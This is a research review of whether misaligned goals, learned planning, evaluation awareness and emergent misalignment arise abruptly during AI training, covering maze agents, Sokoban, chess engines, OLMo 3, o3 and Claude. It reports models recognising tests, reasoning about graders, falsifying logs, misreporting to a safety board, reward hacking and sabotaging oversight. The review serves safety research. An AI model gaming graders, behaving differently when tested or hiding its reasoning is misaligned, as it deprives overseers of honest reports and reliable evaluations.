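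This result comes closer than any other with the learning coefficient to detecting a change of goal on data where the old and new goals agree. But the estimates varied much more within each phase and between runs than on the training mixture. An observer would need to know how often such spikes occur when nothing important has changed before using them as an alarm. The mice had also trained on episodes that rewarded the change, so the result doesn't show what would happen if training never distinguished between the goals.

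In that case, the agent should learn whichever goal has the lower λ, since the theory favors lower λ at equal loss. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) also relies on this principle. Mice that train only with the cheese in the corner learn to seek the corner, which fits the theory if corner-seeking has the lower λ on those episodes. It probably does, since a corner-seeking mouse can ignore the cheese, but the estimates are too noisy to confirm this.

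### Can simplicity favour a misaligned policy?

A misaligned policy might win even when it earns less. By the free energy formula, the posterior favours a simple policy over the best one, despite a regret higher by δG, if its λ is lower by enough:

δλ > (n / log n) × δG.

Here δλ is the difference in λ. After a billion episodes, n / log n is about 48 million, so if the simple policy loses only a millionth of a unit of reward per episode, its λ needs to be lower by only about 48. The argument is most worrying when the two policies differ only in rare situations, because δG is then tiny. Elliott and colleagues suggest some extensions, which they didn't test. The argument could help explain goal misgeneralization, and similar reasoning may apply to reward models that learn to prefer long answers or lists over good ones. In varied environments, gathering resources or control may be simpler than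 learning a separate strategy for each task, so the posterior might favour a power-seeking policy that isn't optimal.

Whether the misaligned policy is the simpler one has to be shown case by case, since the formula doesn't imply it. A larger problem is that the formula describes the posterior, and gradient descent may not follow the posterior. Elliott and colleagues call this gap an open problem, and their results suggest how large it is. With a δλ of about 200 and a δG of 0.37, the formula predicts that the posterior will switch to cheese-seeking at about 4,600 episodes. Each training step used at least 9,600 episodes, so the switch should have come within the first step. In the run that the paper presents in detail, the mouse was still seeking the corner after 2,000 steps, or about 19 million episodes. Scaling all the rewards down would delay the predicted switch, but they would have to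 be about 2,000 times smaller to delay it that long.

A shortage of data in the Bayesian sense therefore can't explain why the mouse kept going to the corner for so long. The training method offers a simpler explanation, because REINFORCE strengthens a move in proportion to how often the agent already makes it. A mouse that almost never steps right rarely finds the cheese on its right, so its tendency to step right grows slowly. Once it steps right more often, it finds more cheese and learns faster. This would produce a long plateau and then a sudden change, whichever policy had the higher posterior probability.

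### How much training data must separate the goals?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked how often training levels must distinguish between an intended goal and a proxy, such as the corner, for the agent to learn the intended one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only a fraction α of training levels separate the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then has an average return at most α below optimal. If training stops once a policy is within ε of optimal, and α is no larger than ε, training can stop with the proxy policy. The theorem shows only that training could produce this policy. The Bayesian argument would give a reason to expect it, if gradient descent favored the same policies as the posterior.

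In their experiments, agents given ordinary training on randomly generated mazes sought the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, where the agents collected more keys than they needed. It was about 1% in a third game, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. Elliott and colleagues report phases for values of α between 0.4 and 0.7, far above these thresholds, which helps explain why their mice eventually learned to seek cheese.

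The change of goal was sometimes partial. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved the cheese around a single maze, some mice found it only in certain positions, and the share of successful positions grew with α. A monitor designed to detect a single switch from the wrong goal to the right one could misclassify such a mouse.

They also tested a way to prevent the problem without looking inside the network. An adversary searches for levels where the agent's regret is high and makes it train on them more often. A mouse that seeks the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary selects those levels even if nobody has thought of the corner as a possible goal. The team proved that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return on any mixture of the available levels is within ε of optimal. This guarantee assumes that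 the adversary can find or create levels that expose the wrong goal, and that the reward is correct on them.

In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, every version of this method produced cheese-seeking when the goals called for different behavior in only 1% of levels, and some worked with fewer. The best version, which calculated the highest possible return for each level, succeeded in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But in the keys-and-chests game, a version that estimated the highest return from experience did worse than ordinary training.

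### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train AI systems in several stages, so a goal may carry over from an earlier stage instead of forming in the current one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. They then trained some of the agents in a second stage with a different object. They tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first.

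The agents had never had to choose between two objects, but their choices were quite consistent. A score for each object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. After the second stage, the agents remained attracted to features of their first goal, even when the second goal didn't have those features.

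A feature shared by both goals became more attractive and limited how much the agent learned about new features. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises those values only until the current goal reaches a certain total. Suppose that total is 10 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross makes red worth 5 and a cross worth 5. If the next goal is a red diamond, red already provides 5, so training adds only 2.5 to red and 2.5 to diamond. The agent now values crosses at 5 and diamonds at 2.5. Offered a black cross and a black diamond, it will tend to choose the cross, even though its most recent training rewarded only diamonds.

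This model predicted the preferences of 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects, using the same 57 fitted numbers for every agent. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. The order of the stages sometimes mattered, especially when the goals shared a feature, but a version of the model that ignored order did almost as well overall. The results come from one kind of network in simple mazes, with one run for each training sequence.

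So a second stage without abrupt changes isn't reassuring by itself, because the agent may still be pursuing something it learned in the first. Brown and Young measured preferences only after training had finished, so their results don't show whether the preferences shifted suddenly or gradually within a stage. Running the same choice tests on checkpoints from the second stage would show this and give researchers a known change in preferences to test λ against.

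## Has learned search been seen forming during training?

Researchers have seen one kind of agent, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban, develop internal plans early in training, at about the time it began to benefit from extra computation. Later work on finished networks found a mechanism that extends several possible routes and selects among them. But nobody has shown that this mechanism appeared suddenly, or checked whether the learning coefficient changed as it formed.

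### Telling search from a memorised response

A network that has memorised good responses to many situations can look as though it is searching. Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced the Sokoban agent in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) and judged it by behaviour alone. They argued that an agent that plans should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute. Their agent did all three, but a large enough collection of rules of thumb might do the same.

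Evidence from inside the network is stronger. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The researchers therefore looked for representations of future actions, watched how these changed as the agent computed, and altered them to see whether its behaviour changed to match.

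An agent could pass most of these tests with only one plan. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a plan, a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several complete or partial plans and selects the one with the highest predicted value. A network might improve a single plan step by step without comparing it with another.

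### Reading the Sokoban agent's plans

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learns from reward alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Its network is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one move to the next. Before each move, it passes this state through three layers three times.

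Bush and colleagues read the state with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Each used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square.

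At the second layer, the box probe had an F1 score of at least 0.91 for every direction, where 1 means finding every case with no false alarms. A similar probe given only the contents of the square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. The agent's state therefore contained information about future pushes that a probe could not extract from the square's contents alone.

The plans grew over several rounds of computation, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the agent first represented a short route that a box could not take, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it first assigned two boxes to one target, then reassigned one of them. These are selected examples, but a test with extra computation also suggests that the agent was searching. The team built levels in which the obvious first push blocks the entrance to a corridor with another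 box and target at its far end. They gave the agent extra "thinking steps" by holding it still while its network kept running. The agent solved at least half of the levels with two-square corridors without any thinking steps, but needed three to do so with 14-square corridors. Longer corridors should slow a search that works back along them, but not a memorised response.

To test whether the plans controlled behaviour, the team wrote new ones into the network. In 200 levels with a short path and a long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short path and its pattern for a direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when the team added random patterns. Redirecting a box worked less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, but still far more often than with random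 patterns. The agent always failed another set of levels without thinking steps, but it solved some when the team wrote in one crucial move.

These interventions changed the route, but the boxes still had to end up on the targets. They are good evidence that the agent uses plans, but they don't show that anyone can change what it plans for.

### What the checkpoints show

Bush and colleagues also examined 50 checkpoints, taken every million moves over the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. They trained new probes for each checkpoint, because the agent's future behaviour changes as it learns. They also counted how many of 1,000 levels the agent could solve only when it had five thinking steps.

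The plan representations mostly formed early in this period and improved slightly over the rest of training. The agent's ability to refine its plans during thinking steps also appeared early. In all three layers, thinking steps tended to help more at checkpoints with clearer plans. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent benefits reliably from extra computation only once its plan representations are well enough formed.

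They describe the representations as emerging early, not suddenly, and report no test of abruptness. Their main comparison, between the clarity of the plans and the benefit from thinking steps, shows that the two developed together but not how quickly.

The coincidence is also weaker evidence than the interventions, because many other things improved during the same period. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, an agent of the same design solved 80% of test levels after 20 million steps. The probe score may also rise partly because the agent becomes more predictable. Early in training, when it acts largely at random, even a perfect reading of its state couldn't show which way it would push a box 20 moves later. Repeating the interventions at each checkpoint would show when the plans began to control behaviour, but the team intervened only on the finished agent.

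Taufeeque and colleagues followed a similar agent for longer, comparing its success with eight thinking steps and with none. Most of the benefit from the thinking steps appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels, the benefit then grew slightly until about 200 million training steps and levelled off, while on medium levels it slowly shrank.

The agent may still have been planning even though the benefit shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that it had become better at judging when to take more time. The finished agent sometimes walks in a loop before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When the researchers gave it six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. Its plans also improved faster during loops than at other times. Someone who tracked search by the benefit from extra computation could therefore mistake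 better use of time for a loss of search.

### Does the agent compare plans?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with little confidence, that the agent probably did not search. They couldn't find a representation of how good each plan was, and the thinking time the agent needed for a level didn't match the amount of work the level took A*, a standard search algorithm.

A closer look at the weights supports the opposite conclusion. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that parts of the network's state, called path channels, each represent movement in a particular direction across the grid. The planning process has four main parts.

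1. Some weights start paths at the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. Other weights extend each path a square at a time, and prefer to continue straight on.
3. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it.
4. Where two paths for the same box conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

In a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active when the team removed the connections behind this suppression. Clearing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The team found the same path-extending weights and form of selection in four other trained networks.

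They conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective. The network generates alternatives and selects among them, but its objective is harder to identify. During training, the agent loses 0.1 reward for each step, yet the path channels don't record a path's length. The network usually selects shorter paths because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the team used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Since selection depends partly on which path connects first, whether the agent meets the definition depends on how explicitly the network must represent its objective.

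This analysis also describes finished networks. The agent might have represented single paths for millions of moves before it could erase bad ones or choose between good ones. Bush and colleagues' checkpoint measurements can't show whether this happened, because a probe can find a clear plan whether or not the network compared it with another.

### Chess networks

An older record of an agent's development comes from chess, but it does not cover learned search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a hand-coded tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Training teaches the network to predict which moves the tree search will favour, and learning some look-ahead of its own could improve those predictions.

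McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed AlphaZero's network for human chess concepts at checkpoints throughout a million training steps. Many concepts became easier to detect starting around step 32,000. The network learned the basic value of the pieces between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and standard openings between 25,000 and 60,000. At first, it gave all 20 legal replies to the opening move 1. e4 equal probability, so four common replies had a combined probability of 20%. That share rose rapidly to 80% after step 25,000. A second training run developed in much the same way.

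These changes were quick, since the openings appeared over only 3.5% of training, but they concern knowledge of chess rather than search. The result closest to search is that probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. McGrath and colleagues infer from this that the network looks at least one move ahead. They didn't intervene on the network, so they couldn't show that it used this information.

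Later researchers did intervene on Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, and tested its network without the tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that changing the network's activity on the squares of future moves had unusually large effects on its choice of move. They also found that some attention heads carried information from the destination square of the third move in a sequence back to the destination square of the first. They followed only one line of play, so they did not test for search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends the evidence to seven moves ahead and to several alternative lines.

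Leela's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which Leela drops a correct move, and attributes this to learned preferences that override its look-ahead. If the same thing happened during training, a test based on moves alone could miss a search mechanism that had already formed. But the Leela studies analysed finished networks, so they don't show when look-ahead appeared.

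### Planning in language models

In a language model, planning usually means preparing for a later word. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides this into two parts. In forward planning, the model represents a later word, such as the rhyme at the end of the next line, before reaching it. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the rhyme. Planning in this sense doesn't require search, since a model might do both without considering a second candidate.

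Most evidence about when planning appears comes from comparing models of different sizes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tests whether models in the Qwen-3 family choose "a" or "an" correctly before a noun they haven't yet written. The smallest model always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and models in between improved smoothly with size. Even models that did badly had internal features for the coming noun, so the representation appears at smaller sizes than the skill. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about a planned word also appears at the line break as models get larger, in three model families at sizes up to 70 billion parameters.

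Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" broadly for this kind of reason, without assuming that behaviour and internal representations change together. But comparing models of different sizes doesn't show how planning develops during training. Planning could improve smoothly from one size to the next and still appear suddenly while each model trains.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a comparison over training. It compares Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, before and after instruction tuning. Both versions planned on some coding tasks and improvised on others, and they sometimes planned towards a wrong answer. Tuning refined planning but didn't create it, so the ability must have formed during pretraining, though comparing two versions can't show when it formed or how suddenly.

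No published study appears to have followed planning across a language model's pretraining checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies the order in which skills emerge in several public model families, using about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens. Researchers could run a planning test on the same checkpoints. To test whether planning emerges abruptly, they would need more closely spaced checkpoints, because a change as brief as the formation of induction heads could begin and end between two of the existing ones.

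### A test for the learning coefficient

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of λ for a Sokoban agent. Such an agent would be a good subject because researchers know roughly when its planning mechanism forms during training and which weights implement it. The mechanism also affects much of the agent's performance, so it should be easier to detect than a disposition that rarely affects behavior.

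A rise in λ during the first 50 million moves would prove little, because the agent learns almost everything else then too. A useful test would compare λ at each checkpoint with the clarity of the plans, the benefit from thinking steps and the success of interventions, after adjusting for how many levels the agent solves. It would also need a control, such as the same network trained on levels that require no planning. If λ rose just as much in the control, the rise would reflect general skill. Estimating λ for only the path-extending weights could then show whether it rises most where the search takes place.

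The theory in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* partly fits Sokoban, because the game has no random outcomes that would violate the theory's main condition. But the theory's main definitions describe a policy that chooses actions from the latest observation alone, so researchers would have to adapt them for an agent that carries memory between moves.

Even a sharp rise in λ would show only when the agent became able to search. To test for a change of goal, researchers could continue training a finished agent with a new kind of tile as the target. If the weights that start paths at targets changed but those that extend paths hardly did, the agent would be using the same search for a new purpose. Researchers could then check whether λ changed when the goal did.

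## Do situational awareness and misaligned dispositions appear abruptly in language models?

Language models' recognition that they are being tested seems to grow over long stretches of training, with larger shifts when developers switch from one kind of training to another. Broad misbehaviour can appear within a short fine-tuning run, but researchers disagree about whether a distinct transition inside the model accompanies it. All the evidence comes from models' behaviour and probes of their internal activity. No published study appears to have used the learning coefficient to track either change.

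### What models write about being tested

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The easiest way to study whether models recognize tests is to count how often this reasoning mentions one. The most complete record across training comes from OLMo 3, a family of language models with public checkpoints from every stage. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) gave checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each. Another model then flagged any reasoning that considered whether the request was a test.

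| Stage | What the model learns from | Checkpoints | Mentions of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Documents | 5 | About 1% at the end |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | Several | High from the first, then slightly lower |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse answers | 1 | Much lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for checkable answers | 10 | Up by about half on average |

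The pretraining figure is hard to interpret because early checkpoints could barely write a chain of thought. The share of attempts containing a usable one rose from 0% to 68% over the same period.

The jump at the start of supervised fine-tuning looks abrupt, but the model was probably just imitating the example answers it was trained on. Bharadwaj and Kirk examined the example answers to 6,735 safety prompts from this stage and found that 21% mentioned a test.

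The later fall is more puzzling because preference training teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair, and the better answers mentioned tests more often than the worse ones (8% against 1.6%). Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that mentions fell because even the better answers contained fewer than the earlier examples had. A reader commenting on *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* objected that preference training should respond to the difference within a pair, so mentions should have risen. With only one checkpoint from this stage, we can't tell whether the fall was sudden.

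The fall may also depend on the prompts. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave OLMo 3 models questions from an honesty benchmark and counted the answers that showed any sign of the model recognizing a test. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share rose at each stage, from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% after reinforcement learning.

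The rise during reinforcement learning is the best evidence on timing. Bharadwaj and Kirk's ten checkpoints ran from step 50 to step 2,300, about 250 steps apart on average. Mentions rose unevenly, and their ups and downs roughly matched across five sets of prompts, which suggests they weren't just noise. This looks more like drift than a single transition, although a change lasting 50 steps could fall between two checkpoints.

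It's also unclear how much of this counts as situational awareness. Another commenter pointed out that the judge had flagged, for example, reasoning that someone might be joking or testing the AI's boundaries. A model can suspect a user of trying to trick it without having any idea that its developers are evaluating it.

### Reasoning about graders in stronger models

A more capable model showed a larger increase. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, one of the company's reasoning models. This part trained only capabilities and came before any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of answers whose reasoning recognised such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though the training included no alignment tasks. In capability tests, that share stayed at zero.

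The researchers also counted "metagaming", their term for reasoning about rewards, graders or oversight that the scenario doesn't mention. Metagaming rose in both kinds of test. In one test, which tempts the model to falsify a log, it rose steadily while o3's reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in that test.

Training may have increased o3's use of its knowledge about evaluations rather than the knowledge itself. In another test, the researchers told o3 that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. Reasoning about evaluation then became much more common over training. There was no such increase when they said instead that a score below the threshold would block deployment. If o3 had only just learned what an evaluation is, it should have mentioned evaluation more often in both versions.

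This growth didn't bring a matching change in behaviour. In a test where o3 could misreport its survey answers to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began. However, Schoen and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* that o3's recognition of alignment tests influences how often it misbehaves in them. A fall in misbehaviour after anti-scheming training could therefore partly reflect better recognition of tests.

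Results on three tests changed differently between the late stage of capability training and the deployed o3, which had also received safety training. On an impossible coding task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3% of answers. In the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 stopped thinking about graders in the log test, which would be very encouraging, or only stopped writing about them.

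Anthropic has seen a similar trend in its Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls the model's growing speculation about graders the most concerning trend of its training. An automated review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found that in about 0.1% of episodes the model considered how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's intent. For example, it chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. Opus 4.8's outward behaviour was still better than its predecessor's on most alignment measures.

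In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn cited the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which reported that the model became more likely over training to say that it recognized a test. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 5 does this significantly more than previous models. Neither report shows whether the behavior increased suddenly during a model's training.

### What models represent without writing it down

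Heidari and colleagues built a linear probe from 16 pairs of prompts to look for signs that models recognize tests without saying so. The prompts in each pair were closely matched, but one suggested an ordinary user and the other an evaluator. The average difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt gave a direction running from tests to real use. The team then tested whether this direction separated real chat logs from the honesty benchmark's questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models they tried. Chat logs and benchmark questions also differ in topic, style and length, which may have helped the probe, although the matched pairs make this less likely.

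In OLMo 3, the base model's representations already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning sharpened the separation and somewhat changed the direction that separated them. After that, the direction hardly moved. Its cosine similarity between any two of the three later stages was at least 0.998, where 1 means identical. Yet the 32-billion-parameter model's mentions of tests nearly doubled over the same stages.

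So the basic distinction probably forms during pretraining, when models rarely mention tests. Heidari and colleagues examined only the finished base model and one checkpoint from each later stage, so it is unknown whether the distinction forms suddenly.

The probe also predicted individual answers poorly. Its score on a prompt correlated at less than 0.19 with whether the model's answer showed test recognition, and for most of the models a random direction predicted this just as well. But when the team pushed a model's internal activity towards the test end of the direction, its answers mentioned tests more. In three models, this raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

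Anthropic looked for thoughts about graders that Opus 4.8 had during training but didn't write down. Its researchers applied a tool that translates internal activity into short descriptions to 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of episodes. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions suggested awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's own text had mentioned, though the researchers don't trust the method to give precise rates. They found such signs throughout reinforcement learning, but the 5% is an average over post-training, so it can't show when the awareness grew.

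Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied coding models that they had trained to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes) more often when a task looked like a test. After they removed every detectable mention of tests from one model's reasoning, the model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. A sudden drop in mentions of tests could therefore leave behaviour almost unchanged, which matters for any attempt to date a change from a model's words.

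These measurements cover whether a model knows a test from real use and whether it habitually brings this up at the right moment in its reasoning, not what its goals are. A deceptive disposition would need both the knowledge and the habit, but a model with entirely good aims could also have both.

### Emergent misalignment

Misaligned behaviour can appear much faster than this. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

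Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank.

Wang and colleagues also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information about what a malicious answer looks like than thousands of examples do. Broad misalignment still increased as training continued. They take this as a sign that the model already had something like a general option to behave badly, which training could easily switch on. The timing of this increase is hard to judge because later checkpoints were also less coherent, and the team reported results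 from the latest one that was coherent enough.

### A sharp turn in the weights

Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. To follow the change to the model closely, they made it as small as possible by freezing all the original weights and training only an adapter, a small addition to one of the model's matrices. In the simplest case, the adapter is the product of two vectors. One determines which internal activity the adapter responds to, and the other determines what it adds.

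To find transitions, they measured how sharply such a vector changed course. If v_t is the vector at step t, the measure is the cosine of the angle between

v_(t−5) − v_t and v_(t+5) − v_t.

If the vector is moving in a straight line, these two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. A spike in this curve marks a turn in the vector's path. It doesn't show how far the vector moved or how badly the model behaved, so researchers have to test behaviour separately.

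Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the measurement on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 6,000 financial questions that each had a safe and a risky answer. They trained the model on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and saved the adapter every five steps. The curve spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't match the changes in misaligned behaviour. No similar spike appeared when the model later became safe and then risky again. The curve rose and fell many times in every phase, whether the model was becoming safer or riskier.

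This is good evidence that a turn in the weights isn't a reliable sign of misalignment, but it doesn't settle how suddenly the behaviour changed. Rao and colleagues tested behaviour at only every 25th checkpoint, so their behaviour curve is much coarser than their curve for the weights. The behaviour curve they cite in the comparison also comes from a different set-up, with a larger adapter spread over the whole model. They do, however, describe misalignment rising sharply soon after training on risky advice began.

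Even if tests were closer together, each would need many answers. Rao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of eight questions per test. If 10% of 400 independent answers are misaligned, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. A rise from 10% to 13% between neighbouring checkpoints could easily be chance, so the sample size limits how precisely anyone can date the change.

Scoring answers against a cutoff can also exaggerate suddenness. Rao and colleagues, following Turner and colleagues, counted a coherent answer as misaligned if a judge gave it an alignment score below 30 out of 100. Suppose the average score falls steadily from 90 to 10, and individual scores vary around the average with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers counted as misaligned stays below 3% until the average reaches 50, then climbs to 84% by the time the average reaches 20.

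The team also tested how easily misalignment could be reversed. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model, and later training on risky answers barely affected it. Then the team noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the apparent instant recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the restored model misaligned again. Some of what had looked like a lasting change in disposition evidently depended on the length of the answers.

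### Misalignment and training loss

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned several models on different narrow datasets and compared the loss on that data with how harmful the models' answers to general questions were. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuations. If misalignment came from a separate internal transition, it might instead have jumped while the model was still learning the narrow task at an ordinary rate.

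This suggests that misalignment is a by-product of how thoroughly a model has learned the bad data. Misalignment could still appear quickly, though. In some of the runs, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off, and anything that follows the loss closely would also change quickly and then level off. A graph of misalignment against loss can therefore be smooth even if the whole change takes 20 steps.

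Zhang and colleagues also looked for a solution in which a model learns the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised the rate to push training off its current path. They then searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both lower loss and better general behaviour than the other. The differences they found were small and shrank as they tested on more questions. This suggests that the schedules all led to much the same kind of solution, though a narrower one may exist that none of them reached.

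Other results make a single new goal seem unlikely. After fine-tuning, a model's average harmlessness score could be as low as 73 on one question and as high as 99 on another. Predictions based on the model's internal activity on the same questions before any bad training explained between 20% and 50% of this variation. How a model misbehaves after fine-tuning thus depends partly on how it already represented each question.

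Models can also become misaligned without malicious training data. Zhang and colleagues collected human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted ones. The downvoted answers produced more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also produced some. The models trained on upvoted answers may have lost some of their earlier safety training rather than acquired a new aim.

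### When models learn to cheat

Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task or its grader, is a more realistic cause of misalignment than training on deliberately bad advice. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. When the model learned to cheat, its scores on a range of misalignment tests also rose, although nothing in the training rewarded the wider misbehaviour.

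This study comes closer than the others to observing a disposition as it forms, because it ties the change to a particular period of a realistic training run. But the misalignment may have risen sharply only because the cheating did. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever already earns reward, as with the mouse that learned to step right for cheese, and this can produce a steep curve without any special transition in the model's values. Counting successful cheats would also have shown a developer when the change happened.

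In the same study, when researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but showed much less of the wider misbehaviour. If the cheating habit alone had caused that misbehaviour, the instruction should have made little difference. The effect seems to have depended on whether cheating, in context, counted as bad behaviour by the assistant, which fits a change of persona better than a change of habit.

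OpenAI's results are milder. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding problems, and it scored 0% on their main test for broad misalignment. On other tests, though, it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a part of o3's training in which successful cheating stayed very rare. They ran some of Anthropic's misalignment tests on the model and found no misaligned answers, misaligned reasoning or signs of a villainous persona. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, since a model that seldom cheats has little to generalise from. But o3 did take misaligned actions in other tests, often for reasons that are unclear from its chain of thought, so the absence of a villainous persona is limited reassurance.

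### Do persona features give an early warning?

In this research, a persona is a character with consistent traits that a model can imitate. Wang and colleagues looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down the model's internal activity into features that are each active on only some text. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much more active each became after training on bad answers, then tested the effects of strengthening or weakening each of the top 1,000.

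Ten features affected misalignment most. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the aligned and misaligned models in the study.

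The feature sometimes indicated a problem that the behavioural test did not detect. The team trained models on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. When 5% of the answers were bad, the feature was already clearly more active, but misalignment scores were still zero. Mild misalignment appeared only when the share of bad answers reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in the model that had learned to cheat at coding, although that model scored 0% on the main test.

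"Early" here refers to the amount of bad data, not to time. Each mixture produced a separate model, which the team measured after training. Showing that the signal comes first would require tracking the feature and the behaviour through a single run with closely spaced checkpoints. The signal at 5% may also have been a false alarm rather than a warning, because those models never became misaligned on the test. To judge this, an observer would need to know how often the feature rises during ordinary, harmless training.

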